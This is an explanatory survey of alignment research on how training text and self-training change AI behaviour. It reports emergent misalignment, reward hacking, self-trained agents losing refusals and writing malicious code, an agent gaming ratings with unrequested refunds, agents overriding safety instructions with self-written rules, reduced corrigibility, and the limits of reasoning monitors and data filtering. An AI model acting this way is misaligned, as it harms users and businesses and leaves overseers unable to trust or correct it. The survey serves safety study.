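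On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. The copy trained on writing about aligned AIs and the one trained on writing about misaligned AIs scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests. The aligned copy did better in a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the untouched copy on all seven. In tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

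These results narrow the earlier finding considerably, because reading about AIs changed how models answered questions similar to what they had read but had no consistent effect on how they behaved as agents. OpenAI suggests that documents on either side may simply have made alignment more salient to the model.

The follow-up does not show that reading is harmless. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of added text, compared with 5.5 billion in the main versions of the earlier experiment, and acknowledges this may have been too little. It also did not filter the ordinary writing about AI that all three copies had read. Scores in the blackmail scenario did not improve during reinforcement learning, unlike those on the other conversation tests. This would make sense if blackmail came partly from pursuing a goal, but a single scenario is weak evidence for that explanation.

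### What models say they prefer

Reading might also give a model preferences that no developer chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

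P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If their averages differ by 1 and their variances add up to 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. The formula would fit a model's answers badly if they were inconsistent. It fitted larger models' answers better, and the largest almost never preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

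To compare human lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, in which saving *N* lives has the utility

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

From these curves, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. The researchers call this reduced corrigibility, but they caution that it does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Reassuringly, larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion.

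The ten-to-one figure is less reliable than it seems, because a fairly small shift in how a model answers can greatly change the apparent value of a life. If the curves for two countries have the same slope, *a* = 1, a ratio of ten to one corresponds to a difference in *b* of ln 10, or about 2.3. Halving that difference reduces the ratio to about 3.2.

The question is also ambiguous. It asks which state of the world a model would prefer but doesn't say that the people in the other option will die, so a model might treat the options as two pieces of news rather than as a decision about whom to save.

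The preferences also depend on which answers a model may give. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o ranked lives by country on a four-point scale with no neutral answer. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it consistently valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of those answers 48% to 100% of the time. Presenting the options in both orders helps detect indifference, but cannot show whether a model would have declined to choose.

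To override an instruction, a preference must also affect what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some consistency beyond the two-option format. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is only weak evidence that a model would act to save it.

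A post on LessWrong, *do llms have desires*, describes a more direct test. The researchers first reproduced the earlier kind of result in seven recent models, including the unequal values placed on people from different regions. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that good work would bring about a particular outcome. None of the models reliably wrote better for an outcome it had rated highly, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives, although telling them to try harder did improve their work.

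One objection is that the models may not have believed the outcomes were real. The researchers reply that the models did worse when told that good work would lead to something harmful, such as bioweapons research, so the stated outcomes could affect them. But the test measured effort, and a weak preference might still determine which of two equally easy actions a model takes. For now, the rankings are poor evidence that a model would protect what it says it values by disobeying an order.

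### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach a particular skill or style. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code also changed how it answered questions unrelated to code. Its answers included malicious advice and calls to enslave humans, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

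The insecure code alone did not explain the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and the hostility largely disappeared. A programmer who hides a flaw in a customer's software probably has bad intentions, unlike a teacher who shows the flaw to a class.

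Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four open models by fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another model judged between 17% and 35% of the answers to be misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. After fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields, the rate was never above 0.5%, a difference far too large to be noise.

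One explanation is that bad examples bring out a character the model had already learned in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI models before and after the harmful training. They found that a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", strongly controlled the effect. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern is active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

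*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes earlier safety training. This may be part of the cause, but Wang and colleagues also found the effect in models that had no safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* more directly supports the persona account. It reports a shared pattern that was present in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%.

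The model's starting point also affects how far a bad lesson spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The same bad lesson may therefore do much more damage on some subjects than on others.

If the hostile character comes from pretraining, it should be traceable to what people have written. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns behind the effect, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Such stories may supply the character, but models did not reliably become misaligned when fine-tuned on those documents. They did when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material.

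A model can also take in a belief that doesn't guide its behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the way developers score its work, as Composer did with its broken calls. Models that learned to do this became more misaligned in other ways. To prevent this, the researchers trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good values. The model adopted the belief and held to it in debate, but the wider misalignment still occurred. Telling models during reward training that hacking was acceptable worked much better. Here, a model's actions in training, and what its instructions imply about the reasons for them, seem to matter more than what it has read about hacking.

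### Learning from strangers

Researchers chose what to teach the systems in these experiments, but a system that learns from the public also takes in whatever strangers decide to teach it. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

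Some of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, so it was obeying them, much like a jailbroken model today. Tay is often cited as a machine that absorbed the internet's prejudices, but the posts alone do not show how much it had learned and how much it was copying.

Composer, like Tay, learns from its users. Most people who use a coding tool want working code, whereas many of Tay's users wanted to see what they could make it say.

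## How self-training can weaken trained limits

A system's limits can weaken even if nobody teaches it anything bad and it never decides that it knows better than people. Suppose a personal assistant prepares a woman's papers for a hospital appointment and leaves out her insurance number. She complains, so it writes itself a rule to always include every relevant record. The rule helps with her next appointment. A month later her employer asks which days she will be away, and the assistant sends her diagnosis along with the dates. It was trying to help each time, but it applied a rule it had written for hospital paperwork to a request from her employer.

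Retraining can have a similar effect without any written rule. When a system adjusts its weights to get better at one skill, it may also change behaviour that nobody is measuring, such as how often it refuses a dangerous request.

### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, that writes its own programming puzzles and learns by solving them. Each puzzle has a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns an input of 3 into an output of 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

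Training repeats the same steps:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one.
2. A computer runs the program to check that it works, gives the same result twice and avoids certain risky software packages.
3. The same model tries several times to solve the puzzle, and the computer checks its answers.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers, and also for having written a puzzle of suitable difficulty.

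The reward for writing the puzzle is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. The reward is 0.75 for a puzzle that the model solves one time in four. The model therefore gets the most reward by writing puzzles that it can solve, but only rarely.

The method raised the average score of one model with 7 billion weights on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on code. The "zero" in the paper's title refers to the method needing no exercises written by people. But the model had already been pretrained on a large body of human text.

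### The remark about "less intelligent humans"

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. At step 132 of training, while planning a puzzle, the model wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function and that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and say such systems still need oversight.

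The assignment explains much of the remark. The model's instructions called for a puzzle that would challenge a "test subject" and described it as an I.Q. test. Training also rewarded puzzles that the solver usually got wrong, so the model was supposed to outsmart the solver. The instructions do not explain the low opinion of humans, but the model could have picked that up from the human writing it had read, which includes many boastful machines.

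Zhao and colleagues also print only one of the several worrying passages they mention from the Llama model, and they don't say how many there were. Without a comparison with the same model before self-training, readers can't tell whether the process made such remarks more likely. The model did nothing to act on the remark beyond writing a Python puzzle. It would be more informative to know whether this kind of training changes which requests a model will carry out.

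### Refusals before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this on four of the models that Zhao and colleagues had released. They compared each one with the model it had started from, using several collections of harmful requests. One collection, HarmBench, contains 400 requests of various kinds. Another, RedCode-Gen, contains 160 requests for malicious code, which the researchers gave only to the two coding models.

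| Model | Safe answers on HarmBench, before → after | Refusals on RedCode-Gen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The models also did worse on two further collections, so safety fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the drops are small, such as the first in the table, which amounts to 18 requests out of 400. The smaller coding model had a much larger drop on malicious code, refusing 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and only one afterwards. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety tended to fall as training went on.

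A commenter in a forum discussion, also titled *Absolute Zero*, suggests one way self-training might weaken a model's limits. The model might discover that a puzzle is harder if it includes an unethical request. It would then learn to ignore its ethical limits to solve such puzzles, and this might lead to emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in a narrow setting spreads to other settings. But Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.

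The models may have lost some of their caution as training changed their weights for other purposes. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to. If that happened here, the cause may be further training in general. Comparing a model before and after self-training cannot show whether exercises written by people would have done less damage.

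These four models also started with fairly weak limits. They had been pretrained but hadn't received the usual training as assistants, and the coding models already accepted about two-thirds of the requests for malicious code.

SEAgent, which operates a computer, started with clearer limits. It teaches itself by practising the parts of tasks where it recently failed. Shao and colleagues tested it on tasks that involved some risk, and the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. On tasks with phishing websites, which try to steal people's details, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. It became safer in only one category, tasks involving the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to keep out bots.

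One user in these tests wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media. The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, but the self-trained one opened an image editor and started the task.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute Zero models with a short round of safety training. This raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64% it had started with.

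### Drift with the weights fixed

An agent can also lose its caution through changes to its harness. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without the notes, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

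Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. This partial recovery supports the researchers' suspicion that agents rely too heavily on past experience.

Another experiment changed only the agent's working procedure. An automatic search tried different ways of organising the agent's work on coding problems and settled on having it write three answers and combine them into a final one. Its refusal rate on malicious requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, so it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message pretending to. Refusals contain little detail, so this step would presumably tend to pass over them too.

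An agent can also learn a bad habit from customer ratings. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved acceptably for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started using refunds to earn more high ratings. Its safety score dropped suddenly, whereas the self-trained models had declined gradually.

Shao and colleagues tested the same weakness in seven leading models by giving them invented histories in which a shortcut had worked. On average, the models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no history. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage the shortcut, so the figure shows how easily a misleading history can sway a model, but not how often real work would produce one.

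### When a shortcut keeps paying

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent scores higher by departing from its training. Agents worked on mathematics problems and could either use a programming tool, which lost them 0.7 points, or reason without it, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, so an agent that could solve the problem either way would score 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without it.

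A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points. Using the tool deducted an extra 0.5 points, so it was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that had just solved several easy problems would still use the tool on a hard one. Two versions of the model Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use the tool, one from pairs of better and worse responses (DPO) and the other from rewards for groups of attempts (GRPO).

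| Model | Used the tool on hard problems, at first → after five rounds | Correct answers to hard problems, at first → after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The weights did not change during these rounds. The agents saw a record of their earlier choices and rewards, and that was enough to undo the extra training. After five rounds, both specially trained versions were less accurate than the original model.

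It is less clear whether the agents were pursuing the wrong goal. Their instructions told them to maximise reward and learn from experience. At 5 points per correct answer, the DPO version's change in habits lowered its reward by about 0.52 points per hard problem, because it lost more through errors than it saved by skipping the tool. But in a sample prompt in the paper, an olympiad problem is worth only 1.2 points. At that rate the savings would almost have made up for the errors, and skipping the tool would have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

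Han and colleagues also looked at whether agents copy one another. In one game, eight agents, each with some capital, chose whether to join a group scheme. If enough of them joined, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few joined, those who joined lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The researchers had trained some versions of the model not to join, which they called refusing to collude.

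When the scheme needed only four agents to succeed, the original model joined 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The training reduced joining at first, but agents joined more often over three rounds as they saw the scheme succeed. In one run with the GRPO version, the number who joined rose from five to seven to all eight. When the scheme needed six or eight agents, early failures made them less likely to join, and by the last round they had often almost stopped joining.

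This shows that a successful habit can spread through a group despite training against it. The habit was less serious than the word "collusion" suggests. The sample prompt describes an investment in a shared pool that benefits everyone if enough people contribute, and it does not forbid investing. An agent that invested was going against its training but following the prompt's instruction to finish with as much capital as possible.

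The effects of training survived contact with other agents better in a bargaining game than in the mathematics test, where they wore off quickly. Eight agents took opposing sides, such as nightclub owners who wanted a higher noise limit and residents who wanted a lower one. Over six rounds, agents built on the untrained model or GPT-4.1-mini increasingly failed to argue for their own side, especially when it was heavily outnumbered. The failure rate stayed low for agents built on a version of the model that had received DPO training for its role.

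### Comparing agents that change with copies that don't

Agents also make mistakes unrelated to self-teaching, so researchers need to separate these from the effects of an agent's changes to itself. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite parts of their harness with copies that could not. Both kinds worked as personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 files.

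The test has 480 tasks, in 48 sequences of ten. During the first five tasks of each sequence, an agent can learn from feedback by changing its standing instructions, how it handles memory, or its tools. The researchers then block further changes and give it five safety tests, all of which it can complete safely. They ran the sequences with three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for a total of 720 safety tests.

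The agents that learned completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanging copies. But they also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanging copies failed none.

Das and colleagues built their test to search for failures, so those figures do not mean that a self-changing assistant will act unsafely nearly half the time. A program revised each safety task up to five times to find a version that the changed agent would fail and the unchanging copy would pass. The unchanging copy's failure rate of zero is therefore largely a result of the search, and the researchers say the cases they found are not necessarily representative.

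A fairer comparison counts all the versions the program tried, including those it discarded. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the unchanging copies failed 833, or 24%. That difference is much smaller, but still far too large to be explained by chance. The researchers designed the tasks to expose problems, so neither rate is a sensible estimate for ordinary use.

The failures show how a useful change can go wrong later. One agent made a tool that hid private details only when asked, instead of by default. Other agents treated a lesson from one urgent job as general permission to skip a confirmation. Agents that could change their tools failed 55.8% of their safety tests, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. A flawed tool may be especially risky because the agent can run it again without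 reconsidering how it works.

A language model judged whether each answer was safe and whether an earlier change had caused the failure. The pairing supports the claim that the learning process as a whole caused the failures, but it cannot prove that a particular note or tool was responsible. To prove that, researchers would need to test a copy of the changed agent with only that item removed.

### Watching the reasoning

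Some of these failures were visible in the agents' reasoning before they acted. Das and colleagues examined 480 reasoning records from Kimi K2.5, half from changed agents and half from unchanging copies. The changed agents overrode a safety boundary in 39.2% of their records, compared with 20.8% for the copies, and were also more likely to keep claims they had no evidence for.

The researchers used these patterns to build a monitor. A program flags suspicious reasoning, and a language model then checks whether the risk is still present. In a test on 192 records, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from changed tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool can look harmless even when a fault inside the tool causes harm.

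False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary use, because harmful outputs should be much rarer than they were in this test. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 outputs were harmful and the monitor performed equally well. It would catch about 7 of them but also flag about 96 safe outputs, so most of its warnings would be false.

Monitoring also requires access to the model's reasoning. Das and colleagues could not study Grok 4.3 in this way because its full reasoning was encrypted. Outside users of such a model would have to rely on the company that runs it to monitor its reasoning.

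### More obedient to the wrong person

In many of these failures, the agent became more obedient to its user, which is the opposite of what people usually fear from a self-teaching system. For example, an agent that stops refusing requests for malicious code is more dangerous because those refusals were one of its developer's limits on what users could make it do.

| What the changed agent did | Whom or what it followed | What it went against |
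|---|---|---|
| Wrote malicious code or made a frightening video | The user's request | Its earlier refusal of harmful requests |
| Offered refunds that nobody had asked for | The ratings it had received | The interests of the business |
| Stopped using the tool on hard problems | The instruction to maximise reward | Its training, and advice in the prompt to use the tool |
| Skipped a required confirmation | A rule it had written for itself | An existing safety condition |

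The refusal results of Shao and colleagues therefore show that developers lost control over what users can do, not that the AI defied everyone. The refunds are a different kind of failure, because nobody had told the agent to give them and the business would not have wanted them. Giving them was misaligned, but it was disobedient only if the business had told the agent not to give such refunds. The mathematics agents came somewhat closer to disobedience. They increasingly ignored a statement in their prompt that the tool was preferable for complex problems, although they were also instructed to maximise their reward.

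SEABench contains the best evidence of disobedience to a standing instruction. Das and colleagues found that an agent often followed a rule it had written for all future tasks instead of a safety instruction at the start of its controller files, which set out how it should behave. The agent disobeyed whoever had set the safety instruction, even while trying to help its user. It only had to apply the newer and more specific rule, not think that its judgment was better than theirs.

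None of the three studies was designed to test whether an agent would obey an order to stop after self-training. An agent that had taught itself to finish jobs without asking might ignore the order. But an agent that had lost its habit of refusing might stop more readily than before, as long as the order came from its user.

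## Limiting what a system reads and how it changes itself

If reading and self-training can both weaken obedience, developers could limit both. They could leave certain subjects out of a system's training text, erase what it has learned, or give it only a closed collection to read. They could also stop it from changing itself, or check each change before it takes effect. Most experiments on restricted reading are about misuse, where the danger is that a system obeys someone who wants to do harm. These experiments provide fairly good evidence about how to keep knowledge from a system, but much less about whether a system without that knowledge is obedient.

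### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would stay ignorant of biological threats if it never read about them. They used fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the text differently for each.

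The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that another language model had compiled. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small classifier, which the researchers had trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could check the remaining documents and select which to drop.

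The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word search caught. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. The milder version used the classifier in the final stage and dropped 5% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The standard test can overstate what a model knows. It has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. Filtering did not noticeably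 lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack, but the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of the safeguards added after training but had no effect on the filtered models. The Wikipedia result matters because a self-teaching system might often retrain itself for reasons unrelated to the missing subject.

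### When a search tool supplies the missing text

The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still use those facts when a prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model answered these questions well when given the relevant abstract, which a search tool could also supply.

Open web access can therefore undo the filtering of training data. If a company removes every description of its server security from an agent's training text but then gives the agent a web browser, the agent can find any descriptions that are online with a search.

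O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up dangerous information without the model's help, so the model would add little in such cases. This is reassuring about misuse by people, but it doesn't address the risk that the system will search for the information itself and use it for a goal of its own.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. It kept the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards held up when someone both fine-tuned the model and gave it an abstract. A company that runs a model on its own servers can more simply control what the model reads while it works. It could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

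### Filtering at larger scale

A larger model might learn a filtered subject from the few scraps of text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. So far, though, filtering has had more effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

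*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found it in models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences. The filtered protein models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap widened.

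These models are small by commercial standards, and companies publish little about their own filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This eliminated 33% of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, calling AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training text of a model whose weights it released.

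Someone who has the right text can restore the missing knowledge cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues spent at most about $80 on rented computing to restore their largest model's performance on viral proteins, and they estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the greater obstacle, since the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

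If a self-teaching system retrained itself on whatever it read online, it could gradually undo its own filtering without anyone attacking it. Cursor's Composer learns from billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle, many times the 305 million used in the attack on the filtered models, though almost none of that text is about biology.

Filtering also removes useful text, and even text that looks worthless may be useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that large models trained for long enough benefit from documents that developers usually discard as poor. They even learned something from documents with the words shuffled. The research covered filtering for quality rather than safety, but it suggests that a broad safety filter could weaken a model in ways that standard tests miss.

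### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers can try to make a trained model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, RMU, continues training until text on the unwanted subject produces nearly random activity inside the model, while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then seems not to know the subject, but it probably retains much of the knowledge. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, undoing RMU took about one-thirteenth as much medical text as undoing word-level filtering.

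Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to prevent learning more actively. They filtered out medical documents and trained a model on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step that made it worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, the results were:

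| Method | Medical text needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Word-level filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with active suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 20× |

Active suppression helped a great deal, but two million tokens is only about 15 novels' worth of text. The amounts are far smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the test was easier. A model had to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical text, not answer difficult questions.

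Developers can also store sensitive knowledge in parts of a model that they can switch off. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model and arranged its training so that virology text mainly changed one module, cybersecurity text another, and so on. Switching off a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and one training run could replace five. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a similar method can work better than filtering when developers have mislabelled some documents, because unlabelled text on the subject still tends to change the removable part.

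This approach might also help with drift. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning where the reward does not quite match what developers want, to collect the unwanted behaviour in a part of the model that they can remove. The models tested had up to 8 billion weights. If Cursor had been able to do this, it might have removed Composer's habit of making broken tool calls without retraining the rest of the model. But developers would probably still need to recognise some examples of the behaviour first, and drift is dangerous largely because nobody may be looking for it.

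### A closed library or a simulated world

Developers could give a system a fixed set of documents instead of filtering the web. A hospital's system might read only approved drug references and the hospital's own records, both in training and in use. This would prevent it from searching for what its training left out. It would also keep the system from reading most stories about rebellious machines and from learning from strangers like those who taught the chatbot Tay to post abuse.

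A closed library would not prevent drift, however. The assistants in SEABench wrote themselves unsafe rules while working with only 89 files, and the Absolute Zero models lost some of their caution by practising on puzzles they had written themselves.

The library would also go out of date, so someone would have to add each new drug warning. It would be too small to train a capable language model. Even with 550 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues trained models that were weak by commercial standards. In practice, the hospital would have to start with a model already trained on much of the web.

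Jake Cannell proposed a more radical kind of isolation in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a 2022 post on LessWrong. Developers would raise AI agents in a "simbox", a simulated world that contains no facts about its makers, and would test and improve the agents' designs there over many attempts. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell wants agents to care about what others value, or about others' power to pursue it, as people do through empathy and love.

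Suppose the simulated world is an island of farmers and fishers. An agent raised there can't plan to escape from a data centre because it has never heard of one. It also has no reason to behave well just to impress the engineers. The engineers could let it rule the island and see how it treats everyone else, a test that would be too dangerous in the real world.

The island would have to be rich enough to produce a generally intelligent agent, but not so rich that the agent could work out that it was in a simulation. Running such a world might also take an enormous amount of computing. Before the agent could do useful work for people, they would have to tell it about the real world, including its makers and its off switch. It would then no longer be ignorant of these things, so if it stayed kind, that would be because the simulation had helped developers find a good design.

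The proposal suits agents that learn by acting in a world, as AlphaZero learned by playing, but not language models, which get most of their ability from human writing. Removing every trace of people from that writing would leave very little to learn from.

### Whether ignorance makes a system obedient

Withholding knowledge from a system can make some kinds of disobedience harder. The theorem-proving system, for example, would have little chance of hiding a copy of itself if it knew nothing about computer security. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on filtering out pretraining text that discusses AI safety, including methods for controlling and testing AI systems. O'Brien is studying how much of this text there is and hopes to see how models behave without it.

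But a capable system can work out some of what a filter removes. People made every scientific discovery without being able to read about it first, and a system that reasons well enough might repeat some of them. Learning that someone can switch it off would be much easier. It might notice gaps in its own logs, or find a half-finished job that it doesn't remember stopping. It could then conclude that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

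A model can also recognise a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well as the unfiltered model's did. They think this is partly because the models can tell which words they have trained on.

This helped with one kind of obedience. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model with word-level filtering refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. But a model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The benefit of word-level filtering would probably not extend to stop orders, which use ordinary words that every language model has to learn.

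O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. They cite two other groups whose models sometimes became easier to trick when trained on fewer harmful texts, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. Disobedience seems more like a tendency than a fact, since a model could learn about it from any story in which a child refuses to go to bed. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned answers by filtering out writing about AI, but adding accounts of well-behaved AIs worked much better.

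Withholding information from a system can make it less obedient. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot obeyed less than it should have if its model of a person left out things she cared about. Suppose developers remove all medical text from a kitchen robot's training. Its owner loves grapefruit juice, but the juice interferes with her medicine, so she tells the robot to stop serving it. The robot has learned that she likes the juice but not that it can interfere with medicine, so it may treat the order as a mistake.

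### Freezing a system, or letting it keep changing

Most deployed language models have fixed weights, so further training can't weaken their limits and developers' tests still apply months later. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested also had fixed weights, yet it refused far fewer malicious requests after reading its own notes. To prevent this drift, developers would also have to freeze the agent's instructions, memory and tools. They would then lose the benefits of learning, such as the extra tasks that agents completed in SEABench.

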